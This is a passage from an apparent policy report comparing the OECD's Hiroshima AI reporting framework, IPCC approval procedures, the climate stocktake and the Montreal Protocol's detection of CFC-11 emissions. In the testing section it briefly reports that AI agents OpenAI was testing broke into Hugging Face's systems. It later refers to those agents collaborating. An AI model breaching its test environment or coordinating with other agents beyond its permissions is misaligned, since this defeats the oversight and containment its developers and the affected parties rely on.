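| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |

Participation seems to depend partly on which government is promoting the framework. Japan started the process and supplied the most reports in the first cycle. France supplied none in that cycle but the most in the second, after version 2.0 of the framework was launched in Paris under its G7 presidency.

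OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, as did Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The French newcomers include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how much of the most advanced AI the framework covers.

Neither year's reports include Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The first cycle was open only to organisations in countries that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule probably excluded Chinese companies, but it did not exclude Meta or xAI.

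More than 50 organisations pledged to report under version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026). They included Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank, but none of the three had a 2026 report listed by the end of November. Amazon and SoftBank had reported in 2025. More than a third of the organisations in the first cycle had not yet reported in the second, although the original rules called for annual reports.

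### One answer about testing

The first questionnaire asks organisations to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives one of the more informative answers. It explains that OpenAI uses both people and automated tools for red teaming, and gives the preparations for GPT-4o, released in 2024, as an example.

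| Needed to judge the test | In OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-4o, in "various snapshots" that the answer does not identify |
| Method | More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, with access for several months; no tasks, prompts or number of attempts |
| Results | None, but a link to the model's system card |
| Failures | None described |

The answer is still useful because it establishes that outsiders had access before the launch and tested in many languages, which matters because safeguards can work less well outside English. OpenAI also names the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside assessors, so an official could ask any of them what they tested and whether they had enough time.

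But the number of testers doesn't measure safety. A hundred people might have found three minor problems or thirty serious ones, and OpenAI might have fixed all of them or half. Elsewhere in the report, the company writes that such findings "often lead to downstream mitigation efforts", but it gives no example of findings that delayed a release or changed a model.

The question was about how OpenAI tests, so it was reasonable to leave the results to the system card, a technical document published with the model. However, a policymaker who wants to compare five companies then has to read five sets of documents, each with its own choice of tests, which the questionnaire was supposed to make unnecessary.

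OpenAI reported in April 2025 that it conducted certain tests in environments meeting "high security standards", with restricted access, logging and monitoring. Fifteen months later, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. That doesn't make the 2025 answer false, since both the models and the test environments had probably changed. But the answer described the controls without measuring them, so readers couldn't tell whether they would hold against a capable agent. Version 2.0 is more specific, with separate boxes for isolating test environments and restricting internet access, but it still records only whether a company has each control.

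### What reviewers made of the reports

The OECD published its own analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to a summary on its website, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those that sold to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Few organisations widely used watermarks or similar markers. Several found that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

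These findings describe what companies wrote. An OECD press release (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports could show only that developers said so, not that the systems had become more secure, because the OECD had not checked the answers and the companies had supplied few measurements. Someone who read only the press release might reasonably assume that the OECD had carried out some kind of inspection.

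Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and conducted interviews. They concluded that most answers in the reports were high-level and difficult to verify. Companies rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores for their safety work, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details about particular models, and one focused on models, so comparing two reports could mean comparing a corporate policy with a product.

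They also noticed that some companies under the most scrutiny gave less detail than they could have and relied on documents they had already published. The reports varied widely in length, although length is a poor measure of quality. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22.

Their remedies include adding quantitative measurements, giving examples of good answers, and stating which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and with what findings. The last seems the most useful because it would let readers separate self-reporting from independent measurement without requiring the OECD to audit anyone.

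Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 did not acknowledge any AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed, so the 15% figure may not hold for them. Still, it suggests that companies tend to report familiar risks when they can choose which ones to cover. Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks and state which measure addresses each one.

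### Incidents gathered from the news

Separately, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find and describe individual events in news coverage. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, while a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm. Entries do not need a company's agreement, so the monitor includes some companies that never answered the questionnaire.

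Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* reports that incidents and hazards in the media rose from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025. It is tempting to conclude that AI became three and a half times as dangerous. But the monthly count depends on at least three quantities:

count = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents that reach the news

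ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so people used AI far more in 2025. If use grew fivefold and journalists covered the same share of incidents, the rate per use fell by about 30%, even though the count rose. Journalists also became more interested in AI, which would by itself raise the count. But the press misses incidents that companies keep to themselves, and may ignore a type of failure once it stops being news. The true rate could have risen or fallen.

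The monitor is better at showing that a kind of event has happened and giving investigators a starting point. It can also alert officials to a new type of harm before anyone has written a study of it.

In early 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports. It has 29 criteria, including what happened and when, the type and severity of the harm, who was affected, and the AI system involved. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the format is meant to support both mandatory and voluntary reporting through the monitor. Regulators in Canada and Japan could then describe similar incidents in the same terms, and companies could supply technical details that newspapers would not have.

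Even with standard reports, calculating a rate would require a figure for use, which companies hold. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire includes a question on whether a company publishes aggregated usage statistics. The question is meant to help people understand AI's economic effects, but the statistics could also supply part of the denominator for a rate.

The OECD's written submission to the first UN Dialogue describes the monitor, the incident format and the Hiroshima reports. It attributes the 25 reports of 2025 to "9 organisations", but the OECD's own list shows 25 organisations in nine countries. The error is harmless, but readers would need the list to notice it.

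### Evidence nobody else has

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it reveals information outsiders cannot collect. A researcher can test a released model, but cannot see who inside the company can stop a launch or how staff handle a warning. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* says such disclosures can become a "collective body of evidence" for policymakers. Critics reply that companies will disclose whatever makes them look responsible.

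Bogen and colleagues found that smaller organisations, which had fewer public documents, tended to answer directly in the report, while larger firms with extensive documentation more often referred readers to other sources. The reporting framework therefore adds most to public knowledge about companies that outsiders knew little about, and less about the frontier developers whose evidence governments most want. Reports also cannot include confidential information, which further limits what governments can learn from those developers.

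Participants strongly object to ranking the reports because they think it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits to a failed safeguard gives its critics more to quote than a vague competitor does. But if nobody compares the reports, companies aren't rewarded for candour either. Governments could reward them by giving weight to detailed reports when buying AI systems, as Bogen and colleagues suggest.

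Self-reporting works better when someone can catch a false report. States report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, but scientists can check those reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. An unreleased model gives outsiders nothing comparable to measure. The best substitute is to treat each company report as a dated statement that an investigator can compare with the company's records after something goes wrong. OpenAI's answer about secure testing would be a good place to start.

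Making reports compulsory might also help. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that listed companies in Britain cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions annually. However, those companies had to publish a number, whereas a law requiring companies to complete the current OECD questionnaire would mostly produce more checkbox answers.

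### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France tried a different approach with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration for governments and companies to sign together. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the companies and reports that signatories promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. They also promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate".

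These promises address two weaknesses of the Hiroshima reports. Outside testing would provide independent measurements, whereas the reports contain companies' descriptions of their own methods. Alerts could reach other companies and governments while they still had time to act, but a yearly questionnaire is too infrequent for that. A working alert system would probably have led OpenAI to disclose sooner that its agents were collaborating.

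The Call's wording is weaker than the aims President Emmanuel Macron described. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, he said participants in the Paris talks had backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts and accountability for developers. The phrase "where appropriate" allows a company to decide that a particular model does not need an outside test. The Call also sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

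OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the named signatories, were already reporting to the OECD, so the Call's additional requests apply mainly to companies that had already agreed to disclose something. Mistral signed without having filed the Hiroshima report it pledged in May. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Meta has not reported to the OECD either.

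## Climate: the IPCC and the UN climate negotiations

The climate forums have existed long enough to show how a policy track and an evidence track work together over decades, while the AI forums are still too young. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. In 1992, governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which they still negotiate. The IPCC assesses published research and takes no measurements of its own, as is also true of the UN's AI Panel. Governments must approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, a step the AI Panel does not require.

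The IPCC's history suggests that government approval of its reports commits governments to less than a common defense of the process assumes, and that the approval sessions cause only a small part of the delay. That defense holds that governments' commitment to the findings is worth a later and less blunt report.

### How the IPCC makes a report

Each assessment has three main reports, by separate working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions (mitigation). A shorter synthesis follows. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out the steps for a working group report:

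1. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget.
2. The working group's officers choose the authors, partly from lists that governments and observer organisations supply.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to review it.
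4. Governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Governments later comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
5. Delegates meet, usually for about five days, to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the chapters behind it as a whole, without negotiating the wording.

Under the procedures, any expert can also send evidence for the first draft directly to the lead authors, who decide what to use. Submissions should be supported as far as possible by peer-reviewed references and include copies of any unpublished work cited.

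After finishing a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies, which the rules of the International AI Safety Report do not require. But Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that most of the published government comments on one summary did not name the country that made them.

The biodiversity body IPBES also approves its summaries line by line, but it has a formal approach to including Indigenous and local knowledge as evidence. Much of this knowledge never appears in a journal, and IPBES holds workshops with the people who have it. A forum that wants to learn from people who have seen AI systems fail in use could borrow more from this approach than from the IPCC's, which relies on published literature.

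Authors have some protection during the approval session. The written rule is only that delegates should consult the chapters' senior authors to make sure the summary is consistent with the chapters. In practice, according to Hughes, the authors explain the science from the podium and judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying report. A delegation therefore can't easily insert a claim that the chapters contradict. Under the IPCC's governing principles (2013), governments should seek consensus, and dissenting views can go on record if they don't reach it.

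After governments have accepted the chapters, the authors may still change them to match the approved summary. They have to list these changes in writing, and they will already have judged the new wording consistent with the science. This makes the rule less worrying, but a negotiated sentence can still affect the chapter it was supposed to summarise.

### Four figures deleted in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's fifth assessment of mitigation. Reviewers had already sent more than 38,000 comments on the report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), written by reporters who followed the talks, describes the meeting.

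The draft sorted countries into four income groups and showed the emissions of each. The authors said they chose income because it was commonly used in research and explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. They said using four groups kept similar countries together, and argued that alternatives, such as dividing countries into developed and developing, would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remained low.

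Several developing countries objected that sorting countries by their income at one moment biased the results and ignored history, and that the World Bank had not designed these income groups for climate policy. The question was more sensitive because governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015. The older Kyoto Protocol had set binding targets only for developed countries. Hughes explains that developed countries wanted to reopen that division, while some developing countries with growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it. A chart of emissions by income group would have helped the developed countries' case.

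The authors assured delegates that the groups were only a way of presenting data and had no meaning outside the IPCC. The objectors replied, probably correctly, that policymakers would use the summary in the negotiations.

A smaller group of delegates and authors discussed the problem for three days. Some countries proposed a footnote to explain that the groups had no wider meaning, but others rejected it as insufficient. On the last day the authors offered to remove the word "income" from that part of the summary, except in one footnote on method. That failed too, and delegates agreed to delete four figures, including one that grouped emissions by region.

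Nobody had falsified anything, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, pointed out that the deleted information was still in the full report. But a minister who read only the summary would not have seen how emissions differed between richer and poorer groups of countries. The authors' veto worked as designed but did not prevent the deletion, because it applies to words that delegates want to add or change and can't keep a figure in the summary if they refuse to approve it.

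In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, attributed this problem to the entanglement of facts and values. He did not think better procedures would solve it. The data in the figures were correct, but someone had to choose how to group the countries, and every available grouping favoured somebody's negotiating position.

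Delegates also changed individual sentences in the same part of the summary.

| Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|
| Emissions rose more rapidly in 2000–2010 than in each of the previous three decades | Emissions kept rising from 1970 to 2010, with larger absolute increases towards the end |
| 80% of emissions growth in 2000–2010 came from burning fossil fuels | CO2 from fossil fuels and industrial processes made up about 78% of the increase in 1970–2010, and a similar share in 2000–2010 |
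| More than half of all CO2 emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, dates from the last 40 years | About half dates from the last 40 years |
| About 75% of growth in 2000–2010 came from energy supply and industry | Energy supply accounted for 47% of the growth, industry 30%, transport 11% and buildings 3% |

The first and third changes made the summary vaguer. The draft put the share in the third row at 55%, which "about half" describes only loosely. The second change mostly concerns dates. Saudi Arabia had wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels", but they stayed in. The IPCC's chairman warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction" of its responsibility, and Belgium reminded delegates that they were writing a summary "for, not by, policymakers".

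The last change made the summary more precise. Saudi Arabia had objected to singling out energy and industry, and the revised sentence gave each sector's share separately.

### What approval usually does to a summary

Berlin was an extreme case. Hughes found that most interventions swap words or reorder sentences, and that some make the text clearer. Approval sessions more regularly make the summaries longer. Mach and colleagues, whom Hughes cites, found that summaries in the fourth and fifth assessments grew by 17–53% on average. The sixth assessment's mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during its approval session. The extra findings and qualifications therefore obscure much of the bluntness. In the sixth assessment's mitigation session, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add "unabated" to sentences about cutting emissions. The word limits those sentences to emissions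 that are not captured, which leaves room for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture.

Approval does not always weaken the science. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed softening the finding that human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept those words. During the sixth assessment, Caribbean states often intervened to support the authors.

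Approval can also compensate for an imbalance among the scientists who draft the summaries. Fourteen countries supplied 60% of the summary authors for the fifth and sixth assessments, and the United States, Germany and Britain together supplied 34%. Hughes says developing countries can use the approval session to contest how scientists from richer countries have framed the subject. That is a good argument for the legitimacy of approval, but only some developing countries benefit much. The EU and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the sixth assessment. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis approvals Hughes examined, 104 typically sent a single delegate, who can't attend two drafting groups at once or easily stay through the final all-night session.

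### From the IPCC to the negotiators

The climate treaty's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA) is, despite its name, a committee of governments. It considers the IPCC's reports and prepares decisions for the annual climate conference, the COP. It can also ask the IPCC to do specific work. In 1998 it requested a report on forests and land use, because the Kyoto Protocol had included controversial rules on the carbon that forests and land absorb, and negotiators needed a method to apply those rules.

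Findings sometimes reach negotiators without going through this committee. At the Bali conference in 2007, negotiators discussed a proposal from an IPCC report for dividing emission cuts between developed and developing countries. They eventually rejected it, but it shaped the talks.

The structured expert dialogue of 2013 to 2015 brought scientists and negotiators closer together. Governments had agreed to limit warming to 2°C, but small island states argued that their communities might not survive that much and obtained a review of whether the limit was adequate. Over four sessions, delegates questioned more than 70 experts, including IPCC authors. Two facilitators, one from Switzerland and one from China, then wrote a report that governments did not have to approve.

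Their report, published in May 2015, was probably blunter than an approved summary would have been. They rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe, and described 2°C as a defence line, with less warming preferable. They also acknowledged that the science on a 1.5°C limit was less robust. Seven months later, the Paris Agreement committed countries to holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

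The dialogue was one of several reasons for the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement. Island states had campaigned for 1.5°C since at least 2009, and Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, an article for the specialist publication Carbon Brief, that the IPCC's fifth assessment has also been credited for the goal. According to Hughes, scientists had paid little attention to 1.5°C before governments adopted it. The Paris conference then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, so much of the detailed evidence arrived after the political decision. The dialogue probably mattered most by making it harder for delegations to argue that 2°C was safe.

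The dialogue's format also helped, because delegates could ask about their own countries without having to agree on a text at the end. Its sessions were spread over about 20 months, whereas the UN's AI Panel had an hour to present its first report in Geneva.

### "Welcome" or "note"

Governments approved the summary of the special report on 1.5°C in October 2018. That December, at the COP in Katowice, Poland, SBSTA had to decide how to respond. Most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, which in UN documents suggests approval of its contents. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, which records that the report exists.

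SBSTA works by consensus, so four countries were enough to prevent a conclusion. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself, and invited countries to use the information in it.

All four governments belonged to the body that had approved the summary two months earlier, so this episode is evidence against the idea that approval secures acceptance. The United States had said in October that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Approval made it awkward for a government to call a particular sentence false, but it did not oblige the government to support the report or act on it.

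The dispute may have mattered less outside the negotiations. Many governments have since adopted targets of net zero emissions by around 2050, about when the report found CO2 emissions would have to reach net zero to limit warming to 1.5°C.

### The first global stocktake

The Paris Agreement requires countries to assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake". The first ended in Dubai in December 2023. It is the closest climate equivalent to a forum with an open submission channel, because almost anyone could contribute and submissions went through a technical stage before ministers negotiated.

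The collection of inputs began in late 2021. The chairs of SBSTA and its sister body on implementation published guiding questions, and governments, UN agencies, researchers, companies and campaign groups could respond. They sent more than 170,000 pages. The treaty's secretariat summarised information by theme, such as emissions, adaptation and finance. Delegates and experts then discussed the material in the technical dialogue, which consisted of three meetings between June 2022 and June 2023. The dialogue's two facilitators, from South Africa and the United States, published a synthesis with 17 key findings in September 2023. They did not have to negotiate it with governments.

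That is 10,000 pages per finding. At two minutes a page, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read all the contributions, so they can't all have received the same attention. The IPCC's reports had an advantage because hundreds of scientists had already checked and condensed the literature behind them. The open channel probably gave a small organisation a way to take part more than a realistic chance of changing a finding.

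Even so, unlike the first UN Dialogue on AI, the stocktake assigned two named people to turn the submissions into findings, which ministers could compare with their own draft.

| Subject | Technical synthesis, September 2023 | Dubai decision, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts consistent with 1.5°C | 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019 | The same figures |
| Fossil fuels | Net zero requires "phasing out all unabated fossil fuels" | Calls on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" |
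| Renewable energy | Scale it up | Triple global capacity by 2030 |
| Natural gas and similar fuels | Covered by the phase-out if unabated | "Transitional fuels" can play a role |

The figures for emission cuts remained unchanged. Governments had approved them in an IPCC summary that March, which is some evidence that approval makes findings harder to dispute. But the figures also describe what the world as a whole would have to do, without assigning a cut to any country.

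The fossil fuel finding was much closer to an instruction, and ministers rewrote it. Their version is weaker in most respects. It states no end point for the transition away from fossil fuels, the words "in energy systems" exclude uses such as making plastics, and each country decides how to contribute. But ministers also dropped the word "unabated", so their version covers fuels burned with carbon capture too. On renewable energy, they went further than the technical synthesis by setting a numerical target.

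Governments must hold the stocktake every five years and are supposed to use its outcome to inform their next national targets, but its findings do not oblige any country to adopt a particular target.

### The timetable for the seventh assessment

The second stocktake is due to finish at the COP in late 2028. Governments have argued since January 2024 about whether all three working group reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment should be ready by then. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree for the sixth time. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes the meeting in detail, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules that remained when the chair suspended the talks.

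| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Reports ready for the 2028 COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Under every option, only the physical science report would be out in time for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028. The other two reports could at best reach the ministers directly. Antigua and Barbuda proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but the IPCC chair's paper indicated that completing them before June no longer looked feasible.

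India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. They argue that a compressed schedule would shut out scientists and officials from developing countries, who need longer to review drafts. An older IPCC survey that Hughes cites gives this argument some support. Among the countries that responded, 32% of developing and transition countries had not organised a government review of any report in the previous two assessments, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. However, Carbon Brief reports that small island states, which have few officials to spare, support a schedule aligned with the stocktake. According to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, supporters of that schedule reply that extra help would do more for inclusion than delay. Saudi Arabia also has an obvious interest in keeping a new mitigation report out of the 2028 negotiations.

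Delaying a finding can reduce its influence without anyone disputing it. The physical science report would be ready first under all four options. The disagreement is over the timing of the reports on impacts and mitigation, which bear more directly on what governments should pay for and which emissions they should cut.

The dispute causes problems before anyone writes a summary. One scientist told Carbon Brief, in *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, that it is hard to accept a nomination as an author without knowing when the work will take place. The dispute has also spread to the budget, because some countries object to spending plans they think favour a particular schedule. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for authors' meetings or much of its own work.

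At an online meeting in early December 2026, governments agreed on a partial budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the talks quotes the chair, Jim Skea, calling it a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries took part, which gives the argument about inclusion some recent support.

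Line-by-line approval accounts for only a small part of the delay in IPCC assessments. An assessment lasts several years, while an approval session takes about a week, or two when the IPCC held them online during the pandemic. Governments have held up the seventh assessment through their separate control over its schedule and budget. A body could let governments approve its summaries without letting them control its schedule and budget, or the reverse.

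Skea said in April that all three reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on a timetable before the end of 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments will next discuss the timetable in Singapore in March 2027.

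## Ozone: atmospheric measurements and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists can check what its parties report by measuring the air, which gives the parties a kind of evidence that the climate negotiators mostly lack and the AI forums lack almost entirely. In 2018, these measurements revealed rising emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, even though official figures showed almost no production.

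### What countries report

Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, each party must tell the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals) in the past year. The figures are due within nine months of the end of that year.

The secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that all of the 198 parties except Armenia had reported their figures for 2024 by late August 2026, although 27 of them had missed the deadline.

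The secretariat compares these figures with each party's limits and asks about any excess. In the same document it followed up eight apparent breaches from 2024. Five of the countries had sent corrected figures that put them within their limits. Eritrea's limit for HFCs, a group of refrigerants, was equivalent to 169,249 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The country first reported 169,266 tonnes, then corrected this to 169,245. Eritrea supplied both figures itself, though the correction may well be right.

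Trade data provide a partial check because the exporter and the importer both report the same shipment. Exporters named the destination for 99% of their 2024 exports by weight, and the secretariat sent the totals to the 161 destination countries. Importers named the source for only 72% of their imports. But neither set of figures includes chemicals that a factory makes secretly and sells within its own country.

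### Three panels of experts

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and they decide who sits on the panels and what the panels do. Three panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its depletion, and technology and economics. According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived guide to their work, the third formed when separate technical and economic panels merged shortly after the parties' second meeting in 1990.

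Hundreds of experts write and review the science panel's assessments, as they do the IPCC's, but governments do not approve the summary line by line. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists co-chairs from Britain, Rwanda and the United States for the latest edition. The panel has released the executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

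The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) answers questions that the parties put to it through formal decisions at their annual meetings. The table of contents of TEAP's 2026 report lists the decision that each part answers. The topics include supplies of halons (used in fire extinguishers), the management of refrigerants over their whole life, and emissions of the gas HFC-23. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allow TEAP to make technical recommendations when the parties specifically request them. But TEAP "does not recommend policy", and it may not judge the merit of a country's plans or regulations.

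The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) answers questions from delegates, so it has less freedom than the UN's AI Panel, which chooses the subjects of its own briefs. But when TEAP reports, the delegates who asked the question are expecting an answer.

Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties may use the Article 6 assessments to tighten the limits on a substance that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus first, but can decide by a qualified majority if that fails, and the new limits bind every party. A delegation that dislikes a finding therefore can't block the response alone, though it could in the climate negotiations. Adding a new substance takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

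Governments can do less than the experts' figures imply. TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between US$1.28 billion and US$1.75 billion from the treaty's fund for 2027–2029, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, a little over half of the lower figure, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. TEAP had published a supplement to its estimate in September, so delegates may have been using different numbers by then. The Ozone Secretariat describes the sum as adequate in its account of the meeting.

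### Members who work in industry

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) and its committees need members from industry, who know whether a substitute for a banned chemical works in a real factory. But those members' employers may gain or lose money depending on what the members conclude. The parties addressed this conflict in *Decision XXIV/8*, which sets out a code of conduct and rules on conflicts of interest. They had earlier told TEAP to revise its draft guidelines on when members should step aside, taking account of the rules in other international forums.

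TEAP members have to declare their interests every year, and the Ozone Secretariat publishes the signed declarations. In one of them, Marta Pizano, a TEAP co-chair from Colombia, states that she is an independent consultant who often works for the agencies that implement the treaty's projects. This might matter to readers because TEAP also estimates how much money those projects need. Her declaration doesn't show that the estimate is biased, but anyone who suspects bias can use it to begin investigating, whereas critics of the UN's AI Panel have no published declarations to consult.

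### Measuring the air

None of this would have revealed the CFC-11 emissions, because the reports were wrong and the panels were not taking measurements. The measurements came from research networks outside the treaty, including the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international research programme, and a network run by NOAA.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, explain how NOAA's network operates. About once a week, staff at 12 remote sites fill pairs of flasks when the wind brings clean air, and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. Six of the sites also have automatic instruments that sample the air several times a day. Three measurement systems measure the same gas, so a fault in one should show up as a disagreement with the others.

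Countries had reported CFC-11 production close to zero since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol required all of them to stop by 2010. Some emissions were still expected, because manufacturers had used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and about 1.42 million tonnes remained in foam and old equipment in 2008, slowly leaking out. As this store shrank, scientists expected the concentration in the air to fall faster each year. Instead, it fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

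### From a concentration to an emission

The atmosphere works like a bath with the tap running and the drain open. If you know how fast the drain removes water and how fast the level is changing, you can work out how much is coming from the tap:

emissions = amount removed + change in the amount in the air

Sunlight removes CFC-11 from the atmosphere by breaking it down in the stratosphere. The amount removed each year is roughly the total in the air divided by the gas's average lifetime, which Montzka and colleagues put at 57.5 years in their main calculation. One part per trillion (ppt) of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 23 gigagrams. These figures allow a rough estimate when combined with rounded concentrations and the rates of decline they measured.

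| | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | about 247 ppt | about 231 ppt |
| Total in the air | 5,680 gigagrams | 5,310 gigagrams |
| Removed each year (total ÷ 57.5) | 99 gigagrams | 92 gigagrams |
| Measured change each year | −2.1 ppt, or −48 gigagrams | −1.0 ppt, or −23 gigagrams |
| Implied emissions each year | 51 gigagrams | 69 gigagrams |

The concentration was still falling in the second period, but so slowly that about 18 extra gigagrams a year must have been entering the air. Montzka and colleagues used a better model, which treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, and compared slightly different years. They found that emissions rose from 54 to 67 gigagrams a year, an increase of 13 ± 5.

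The lifetime is the least certain number here. Associated Press (2018), quoting Montzka, reported that about 2% of the gas leaves the air each year, which implies a lifetime of about 50 years. Using 52 years in the table raises both emission estimates by about 10 gigagrams but leaves the difference between them at about 18. A government could therefore dispute the lifetime without casting much doubt on the increase.

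A more serious possibility was that air had started moving more slowly between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. Less CFC-11 would then have broken down, and its decline would have slowed without any new emissions. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models driven by weather records. They found that such changes might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions, but not all of it.

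The researchers also had evidence that did not depend on the overall rate of decline. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, as new emissions in the north would cause. In their models, changes in air movement alone did not reproduce this increase. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 had begun to contain more of other industrial gases too. They traced that air back towards eastern Asia. The other gases had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to vary with them only after 2012.

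Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it, but they did not name a country. For the official production figures to be right, the share of stored CFC-11 escaping from old foam each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings could release some, but this should have happened first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling.

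### Finding the source

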